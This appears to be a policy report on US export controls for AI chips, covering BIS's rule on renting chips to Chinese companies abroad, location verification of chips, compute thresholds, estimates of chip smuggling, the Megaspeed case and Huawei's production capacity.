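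A rental of 6,000 chips creates a further problem because the tenant uses more than half of the site. BIS says an older provision, section 744.23, already required a licence for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company that was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, and that companies should voluntarily disclose any violations. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* interprets BIS's position more broadly, as a claim that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments "contestable".

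The older advice on cloud services may protect the companies less than they had hoped, because it was about providing computing capacity, while BIS's claim is about shipping the chips. If Nvidia or a reseller knew in 2024 that a data centre existed mainly to serve one Chinese customer, BIS can argue that the chips were "for" that customer all along. But companies read the October 2023 wording together with the advice, and BIS let them do so for three years. An operator that now applies for a licence must reveal its main tenant, which may give BIS evidence against the operator or its supplier, so some operators may prefer to end the tenant's contract quietly.

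The firm's response will probably depend on its plans. If it wants to double the site, the supplier will ask about its customers, and the firm will need a licence for the new chips anyway because Malaysia is one of the five countries with their own licence requirement. If the site is full and the Chinese tenant pays well, the firm can run the existing chips for years. BIS could then add it to the Entity List, which would also cut off American spare parts and software that need a licence. That threat is serious for a company with several data centres, but much less so for one with a single finished building.

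### Did Congress give BIS this power?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers. WilmerHale thinks part of the rule appears to go beyond that authority, because it regulates a service that one foreign company provides to another. A Malaysian operator, for example, sends its Chinese tenant only the results of computations. Opponents can argue that if this was not an export under BIS's earlier advice, BIS cannot make it one by calling the change of customer a transfer of chips.

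Their best evidence is the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would add remote access to the 2018 act. The April 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access and Security Act* (2025), adds "remote access" alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers throughout the list of what the government may control. In one place, it also changes "United States export control" to "United States control". BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the change. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but the bill has not become law.

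A bill that has not become law is only moderate evidence of what the existing law means. An agency may ask Congress for explicit authority because it wants to avoid a lawsuit, even if it thinks it could win one. The size of the House majority also suggests that members wanted BIS to have this power, though a House vote alone does not change the statute.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever they were, and the new rule stops them from getting the same computing power through someone else's data centre. Export rules have also long depended on what a buyer will do with the goods. On this view, BIS is regulating the use of an American-controlled chip, and the rental contract matters only as evidence of that use.

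The argument is fairly strong for new shipments. A supplier that knows its servers are going to a data centre for a Chinese tenant is still making an export, and BIS can attach conditions to that export. The argument is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips in 2023 without any such condition and found a Chinese customer three years later. Renting out the chips doesn't move them across a border or change who owns them, so BIS has to rely almost entirely on its wide definition of a transfer.

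Courts may not settle the matter soon. The 2018 act exempts BIS's work from the usual judicial review of agency rules, so a company might have to challenge a penalty or argue that BIS acted wholly outside its powers. Few companies that depend on BIS for licences will want to do either. Congress could act first. The White House has proposed adding provisions to the annual defence bill on Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and these might give BIS the missing authority if Congress keeps them in the final text.

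The rule's origins are also unusual. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes BIS's statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. BIS still has to run it, and its staff will have to interpret terms that other departments left undefined, such as "significant" computing power.

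### How companies and governments may respond

Law firms are telling operators to review their customer lists and contracts before the February deadline. Katten gives the same advice to companies that finance data centres, because a lender may depend on rent from a tenant that needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to work out how much revenue they could lose and whether they would have to interrupt services. For a data centre with a few small Chinese customers, dropping them all may be the cheapest option, even though most are well below the limit.

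Companies can also press for changes through public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues. BIS issued the text as an *interim final rule*, so it is binding while the agency considers the comments. If BIS raised the threshold to the old low-volume allowance, for example, a customer could rent more than 1,500 H100s without a licence.

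Host governments have a reason to help with enforcement, because BIS threatens trade measures against countries that tolerate evasion. Some were already asking more of data centres. Malaysia's trade minister announced a plan for data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use about a week before BIS published the rule, according to The Vanguard USA, so the plan was not a response to the final text. It would show Malaysian officials how many chips the Singapore firm has imported and how much electricity they use. The officials would still have to ask for the contract to learn whether the Chinese company rents 700 of those chips or 6,000.

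## How can a report about a cluster be checked, and what does a cluster's size show?

A rental contract shows only what two companies agreed to. An official needs other evidence to check whether the Chinese tenant in the Malaysian example uses 700 chips and whether those chips are still in Malaysia. That evidence could come from the data centre's operator, the chips' manufacturer, an inspector or the chips themselves. But even an accurate report of a cluster's size gives only a rough idea of what the models trained on it can do.

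### What the operator already knows

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues propose giving cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity, a role like that of banks in stopping money laundering. Banks have to identify their customers, keep records and block some payments. Cloud providers would record how their largest customers use their chips, verify what those customers report and, in some cases, cut them off.

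Providers already collect much of this information. To bill a customer, a provider has to know who they are, how many chips they used and for how long. To keep the machines running, it also monitors how hard they are working. Heim and colleagues think such records can probably show what type of job a customer ran and how much computing it took.

A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips at a steady high load for weeks, with large amounts of data moving between them. A service that answers users' questions is busier at some times of day than others, and it runs on many smaller groups of chips that exchange little data with each other. The provider can see these patterns without opening the customer's files.

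Measuring the size of a training run requires more information than the bill. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and reports that the run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

- At full rated speed: 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- At 40 per cent of rated speed: about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The developer would have crossed the limit if the chips averaged more than 58 per cent of their rated speed. That would be unusually efficient, but the bill alone cannot rule it out. The provider's technical records could narrow the range enough to confirm the report.

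Neither kind of record shows what data the model learned from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. To check either today, the provider would need the customer's code and data, which most customers would refuse to share. Heim and colleagues hope that *confidential computing*, which uses hardware to keep data secret even from the machine's operator, will eventually let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest.

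Customers could also try to disguise a training run, and the paper lists resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. Checking is also harder when the provider and the developer are the same company. Meta is the only listed user of its Prometheus site, so there is no outside provider's bill to compare with Meta's report. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use, but a government would still have to audit records that the company keeps about itself.

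Even an independent provider may be reluctant to report a customer that provides much of its revenue. Customers could also move to countries with less oversight, so Heim and colleagues think the scheme would need many governments to take part.

### Inspectors and manufacturers

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compares checks that could be ready within about a year.

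| Method | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | Which chips are there that day | Takes a lot of staff time and money |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | The same, at lower cost | The operator can stage it or fake the video |
| Timing of a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is, at almost any time | Shows little while chips are in transit or storage |
| Search of ownership records | Whether a buyer has hidden links to a restricted company | Works before a sale, not as continuous monitoring |
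| Comparison with the buyer's known business | Whether the declared use is plausible | Depends on what is public about the buyer |

BIS could carry out these checks itself, require exporters to do so or accredit independent auditors, although no accreditation scheme exists yet. Avellar favours methods that rely on private companies because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doubts that even this would be enough.

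Exporters have a conflict of interest because they profit from the sales they would be checking. This autumn, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, the chip buyer suspected of smuggling. He said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Huang's count may well be accurate, but it would show only where the chips were when Nvidia looked, not who had been using them or where they went next.

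CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that timing a chip's replies is more cost-effective than inspecting sites. It recommends timing for most checks and a small number of inspections. Avellar suggests a similar combination, in which inspectors use suspicious readings to decide where to go.

### How delay gives distance

Satellite positioning works well for phones but badly for AI chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls. They are also easy to fake, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost at as little as $200.

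The alternative is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. A *landmark*, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. For example, a landmark in Singapore might check a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border.

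- The reply takes 3 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 3 × 100 = 300 kilometres away.
- The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

The chip therefore can't be in China. A slow reply, taking 25 milliseconds, could come from a chip in Hainan or from one in Johor behind a congested network. The method can therefore rule a country out, but it usually can't prove that a chip is in a particular country.

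IAPS estimates the precision at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the calculation method and other conditions. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but often not Malaysia from Singapore. It may also not be enough near China's border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a 3-millisecond reply to a landmark there could come from Vietnam or China.

Confirming that a chip is outside China is much easier than finding one that could be anywhere. A landmark near the chip's declared location may be enough for that. IAPS thinks a software system to do this would probably cost less than $1 million, the price of about 33 H200s at $30,000 each, to set up and run for several years. Finding a chip that could be anywhere requires landmarks in many more places, and IAPS says technical problems remain.

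A small team used existing software to build a working prototype for locating H100 chips within weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. In principle, the same approach could locate chips Nvidia has already exported. The prototype is good evidence that the method works on one chip, but weaker evidence that it would work reliably on millions of chips in data centres with different networks and security rules.

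A skilled adversary might still defeat the check by using unusually fast private connections or extracting a chip's secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by measurable hardware features instead of a key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. IAPS expects that timing would deter most smugglers even if a determined government could evade it. A chip that suddenly stops replying would also be a reason to investigate, though it might have broken down.

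Officials could use the same system to check reports about clusters. If many thousands of registered chips replied from one small area, that area would probably contain a large cluster, whether or not its owner had reported it. IAPS suggests this as a way to find clusters above the limit in Biden's order. The replies would not show whether the chips were working on one job.

### The Chip Security Act

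Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would have required manufacturers to include location technology in their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a more flexible version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. It would not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it would let the commerce secretary waive some rules that might harm American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Manufacturers would have to report credible information that someone had diverted their chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

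The version in the pending defence package would accept either location tracking or monitoring of stocks, according to Eastland. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) lists three methods that the bill allows: inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chip. A sworn statement is easy to provide, but a company willing to smuggle chips would presumably also be willing to lie about it.

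In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements unproven and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, objects that the industry wants proof at global scale before any law takes effect, which nobody can provide without first installing the system widely.

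The security objection to location checks is partly about a different technology. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips should have no "kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that checking a chip's location by timing its responses requires neither. Officials who found an H100 in the wrong country could not turn it off. However, Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could run. Nvidia therefore has reason to worry about where location checks might lead, even if it misdescribes the present bill.

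Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that tracking could expose the chips' locations to attackers. Foreign customers may also distrust American chips that report their location. According to TechInformed, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia loses sales if such fears lead customers to buy other chips, even if the fears are unfounded.

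Hoefer also argues that law-abiding companies would bear most of the cost, while smugglers would find ways around the system. IAPS sees a possible saving for the same companies, because reliable checks on individual chips could reduce the need for licence requirements that cover whole countries. That saving depends on BIS relaxing its rules.

Knowing where a chip is also has limited use without knowing who is using it. Hoefer points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a firm with ties to China. The Chip Security Act would help to find smuggled chips, but the tenant in the Malaysian example could use chips that never left their approved site.

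### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia had developed its own location-tracking software for its AI chips by December 2025. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the software as optional for customers. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling because operators could decline to install it.

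By early November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the system, Fleet Intelligence, to become official partners. On 30 November, three days before Huang testified to a Senate committee, Nvidia extended the requirement to *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) everywhere outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect some customers' sites after delivery but has not announced penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate.

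Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, which have more than twice the TPP of an H100, 100,000 would provide only about 1 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The new requirement should raise that share, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how auditors will verify locations. According to the same source, the cryptographic check of a chip's identity works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100.

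A program on the customer's servers sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Officials may therefore need a customer's help to see where that customer's chips are.

The software also records how busy the chips are and how data moves between them. Heim and colleagues would use this kind of evidence to recognise a training run, so Nvidia could in principle help confirm what a cluster is doing as well as where it is. But Nvidia has announced only checks of identity and location, and many customers would probably object to anything more.

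### Why use size as a threshold?

If all these checks worked, a government could know how many chips a cluster had and how many operations a developer had used to train a model, but not how capable or dangerous the model was. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues nevertheless consider training compute one of the best available ways to choose which models to examine. Lennart Heim, one of the paper's four authors, also led the study of cloud providers.

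They argue that models generally improve with more training compute, and that developers can estimate this compute in advance and auditors can check it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, running 100,000 H100s for 30 days, as in the earlier example, would cost $144 million, far more than most of them could afford.

Some of the companies that thresholds would affect have supported them. In 2023 OpenAI proposed that governance of very advanced AI start with a limit based on capability or resources such as compute, and Microsoft said a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the model limit in Biden's order.

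### What the number misses

Estimates of how fast better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability range from about threefold a year to sixteenfold or more. Suppose a particular ability took 10²⁶ operations to achieve in October 2023. Three years later it would take:

- at threefold a year: 10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations
- at sixteenfold a year: 10²⁶ ÷ 16³ ≈ 2.4 × 10²² operations

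A Chinese company that rented 757 H100s, just below the limit in the November export rule, could complete the first run in about 20 weeks and the second in less than a day. The second result is probably too extreme to use as a forecast, because some improvements may work only in very large models and any error in the annual rate compounds over three years. But even at the lower rate, a fixed threshold soon misses models with the abilities it was meant to catch.

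Even within one company, a model trained with less compute can be more capable. OpenAI has not published training compute totals for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 was more capable on most tasks. If the estimate is right, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered only the older model.

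Developers can also improve a model's results by using more compute after training. A model that uses a thousand times as many operations on a hard problem may solve it when a quick answer would fail, but the extra operations don't count toward the training total. A rule that covers large clusters regardless of their use, as Biden's order did, would at least reveal who has the hardware to do this at scale.

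Further training of an existing model raises a different problem, because the second developer may use only a small fraction of the original compute. The final text of California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with this separately, by covering developers that further trained an already covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

A developer can also train a new model on another model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. The operations used to train the older model do not count towards the new model's total, even though they may have required an enormous cluster. A register of large clusters could therefore show where the older model was trained but omit the smaller cluster that produced the new one.

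Size becomes harder to define when a training run uses several sites. Google has said that it trained its 2023 model Gemini Ultra on chips in more than one data centre. If a company split a run between four sites of 30,000 H100s each, no site would reach 10²⁰ operations per second, although together they would exceed it by a fifth. The 2024 BIS proposal would have added the sites together if the links between them were fast enough, but newer training methods work with slower links because distant groups of chips exchange results less often. A report on the training run would avoid this problem because the number of operations is the same wherever the chips are.

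A cluster's size shows only the most training a company could do there. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, Colossus 2 could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 30 days, enough for 15 training runs at the old limit of 10²⁶ operations. But three companies share the site, and some of its chips may be used to answer users' questions, so any one company may have less than this available for training.

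### A filter that needs adjusting

Pistillo and colleagues accept that training compute is an imprecise measure of risk. They want regulators to use it as a "filter" that selects models for closer scrutiny, such as tests of what the models can do.

A threshold that selects models for testing does little harm if it selects a harmless one, but it misses dangerous models that fall below it. It is therefore most useful for finding the next very large training run, and much less useful for finding a model that matches last year's best but took less computing power to train.

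Pistillo and colleagues recommend updating the threshold regularly, but it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. There is a case for raising it because more ordinary projects exceed a fixed limit as clusters grow, but more efficient training also keeps more capable models below that limit, which is a reason to lower it. A regulator could catch those models by also testing for particular abilities, regardless of training compute, though usually only after training.

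## How well have the US controls worked?

American officials have had three aims for the export controls: to limit China's computing power, to slow its AI models, and to keep large clusters in the United States or under the control of American companies. The evidence of success is strongest for the first aim. The controls have probably reduced China's compute a great deal, even accounting for smuggling. But Chinese models are not far behind, and the American lead in clusters has causes besides export rules.

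### What could China have bought?

Chinese companies' purchases of the H20 chip give only a rough idea of how many chips they would have bought in an open market. Nvidia designed this slower chip to comply with the 2023 limits. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth before the United States required a licence for it in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. Those chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. The same money would have bought 600,000 H100s at $30,000 each, with nearly three times the computing power.

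The comparison slightly understates the value of the H20, whose fast memory makes it better at running models than you would expect from its arithmetic speed. It also assumes that Nvidia could have made the extra H100s when customers everywhere wanted them.

BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* cites an estimate that the United States would have 21 to 49 times China's computing capacity if it exported no AI chips to China. Based on the chip-import figures, the ratio is now about seven to one, although the two comparisons may not count the same chips.

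### How many chips did smugglers bring in?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's AI compute. At the top of the range, China would have got more compute from smugglers than from legal imports and its own factories combined.

In a study that Epoch AI published in April, analysts estimated the number of smuggled chips both from where they leave legal trade and from where they reach users in China. On the export side, they collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, that were allegedly diverted or missing. An alleged scheme at the American server maker Super Micro (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the chips that journalists could not account for at Megaspeed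 (111,000) make up nearly nine-tenths of the H100-equivalent total. Most of the allegations were unproven when the study was published.

The analysts reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The increase matters most. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The true total would then depend on how much smuggling investigators and journalists had detected:

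- 10 per cent detected: 1.5 million
- 25 per cent detected: 600,000
- 80 per cent detected: about 190,000

Epoch AI considers this whole range plausible and uses 25 per cent as its median. It had no direct measure for chips, so it drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, where catching an offender often exposes earlier offences. The export-side estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

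For the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Reporters could find sellers because trading in these chips is not illegal inside China and the sellers want customers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. Epoch AI then added an allowance for chips that bypass the brokers. The resulting median estimate was 700,000 chips, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

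Averaging the two estimates produced the narrower final range. That range may be too narrow, because both rely on several of the same cases and much of the same journalism, so an error in one may well recur in the other.

Earlier estimates are similar, though they are not fully independent either. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for the same year, but it took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS.

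Records that name specific chips show far smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, often as part of much larger contracts. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention and says its totals are almost certainly too low. Its evidence confirms that smuggling happens, but most of the 660,000 comes from unproven allegations and assumptions about undetected smuggling.

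Smuggling seems to have grown quickly, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. One cause was the licence requirement for the H20, which reduced the legal supply of chips and so made smuggling more profitable. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips entered China in roughly the three months after the requirement took effect.

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, but stresses that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the actual amount. Even the lower figure slightly exceeds the median estimate for smuggling. The controls on shipments may therefore have changed where Chinese developers do their computing more than the smuggling estimates suggest.

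### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Another possible sign of smuggling is a mismatch in trade records. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

A smuggler has much more reason to lie about advanced AI chips in Malaysia, where customs requires an export permit for them, than in China, where buying them is not a crime. The same server could therefore appear as a server in Chinese records but as something else, or not at all, in Malaysian records. For example, Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that in October 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers declared as electric components and due to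 be sent on to another Asian country.

There are innocent explanations too. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going. If a Malaysian factory sold a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sold it on to Shenzhen, China could record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Hong Kong. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's plant in Johor, Malaysia, can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that the Taiwanese company Wiwynn also assembles racks there. Also, not every server contains restricted chips, and customs codes can group AI servers with ordinary computers.

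Two countries' records of the same trade normally differ somewhat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* reports that from 2010 to 2019 the United States recorded about 14 per cent more imports from China than China recorded as exports to the United States, partly because of trade through Hong Kong. For Malaysian servers, the Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one. Routine errors probably cannot explain a difference that large, although records for a single product are noisier than those for all trade between two large economies.

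If the whole $3.2 billion trade gap were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the manufacturer's prices in the Super Micro case. At black-market prices, which can be up to twice as high, it could be as few as about 90,000. Both figures fit within Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling. The trade gap therefore supports the view that smuggling is large, but it is a poor measure of the exact amount.

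Malaysian customs has stopped only a little of it. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials have linked one network to seizures worth more than $25 million in at least five cases. These seizures equal less than 1 per cent of the trade gap, though the largest came in 2026, after the period the trade figures cover.

### From investigation to Entity List

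Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Press reports cited by Epoch AI put the total at 136,000 chips or more, of which Nvidia had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. US authorities suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls, and the other 50,000 or so chips could have been somewhere Nvidia had not looked.

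Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises the official account, to which Lau and colleagues add the date of the transfer to the Justice Department:

- 2024: US authorities open an investigation.
- May 2025: Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list.
- Late 2025: the Justice Department takes over the criminal investigation.
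- 23 November 2026: Commerce adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List.

Commerce thus acted 17 months after Nvidia had decided to stop selling. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce passed the case to the Justice Department after hearing from Nvidia's lawyers. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department. Investigators sometimes have good reason to delay a listing, because it warns the target. But Commerce had added no companies to the list since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), so the delay was not specific to Megaspeed. Ten days before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that it was overdue.

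Experts also disagree about how much the listing achieves. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that Commerce left out a designation that extends the Entity List to more foreign-made goods. He therefore thinks the listing will do almost nothing to stop Megaspeed getting Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips worldwide, and that BIS will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default. Tom's Hardware has the better argument for the most powerful chips, but McGuire's objection matters more for slower ones, which that rule may not cover.

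One of the six other companies belongs to Alibaba and had lent money to a Megaspeed affiliate. Alibaba says the company never diverted any chips and that it will challenge the listing.

Another case shows why sellers' checks can fail. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro and two colleagues over the alleged $2.5 billion scheme. According to BISI, prosecutors say the three forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. An auditor who only counted the servers could therefore have missed the scheme.

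In November a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte, the rack's Taiwanese maker, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte says it had obtained every export permit and made the customer sign a promise not to resell to restricted destinations. These measures did not keep the rack out of China, but the serial numbers led to a buyer whom officials can question.

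### Does BIS have enough people and money?

BIS enforces controls on far more than AI chips. In 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million and one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. The administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, which would be a big increase but is still less than a tenth of what Megaspeed alone spent on Nvidia hardware.

Under the November rule, the agency's staff now also have to review licences for five more countries and for large foreign rentals, read the monthly shipment reports and decide which answers to check. More inspectors would help with all of this, but they would not have resolved the Megaspeed case much sooner if the main delay came after investigators had the records, while senior officials in two departments decided what to do.

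### Can Huawei replace the missing chips?

China could make up for lost imports by producing more chips itself, but Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce just under 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with the power of 23 million H100s. At the end of the forecast's range most favourable to Huawei, the share is 6 per cent.

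The forecast depends mostly on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because Epoch AI thinks a shortage of it will limit Huawei's production before anything else does.

| Huawei chip | Assumed source of its memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from a stockpile or smugglers | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
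| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips need foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM to use, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

That longer forecast assumes that CXMT, the main Chinese producer, will raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei will get about two-thirds of the output. Large errors would not change the conclusion much. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could buy at home in 2028, it would make only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

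Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Chinese memory one product generation behind the leaders, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, agrees with Epoch AI that memory is Huawei's main constraint. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis.

The comparison with Nvidia can also understate Huawei's importance to China. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025. On paper, Huawei's output this year would increase that by more than 40 per cent, but the gain will be smaller in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site,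 and went back to Nvidia.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese models?

On some measures, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months, even though China has about a seventh of America's compute. The lag can be this short because developers everywhere get more computing power and better methods each year, so a follower soon matches what the leader could do before.

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. Together with the threefold to sixteenfold yearly gains from better algorithms and data, that gives combined progress of 12-fold to 64-fold a year. A developer with one-seventh of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model after:

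- at 12-fold a year: ln 7 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.78 years, or about nine months
- at 64-fold a year: ln 7 ÷ ln 64 ≈ 0.47 years, or about six months

If China had one-fortieth of the compute, which is within the range BISI cites for a complete halt to exports, it would lag by about 11 to 18 months. This calculation assumes that new methods reach China at once and that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their largest training runs. Neither assumption is quite true, but the calculation still shows why the gap between models can be small even when controls take away a great deal of compute, and why even much stricter controls might gain the United States only another year or less.

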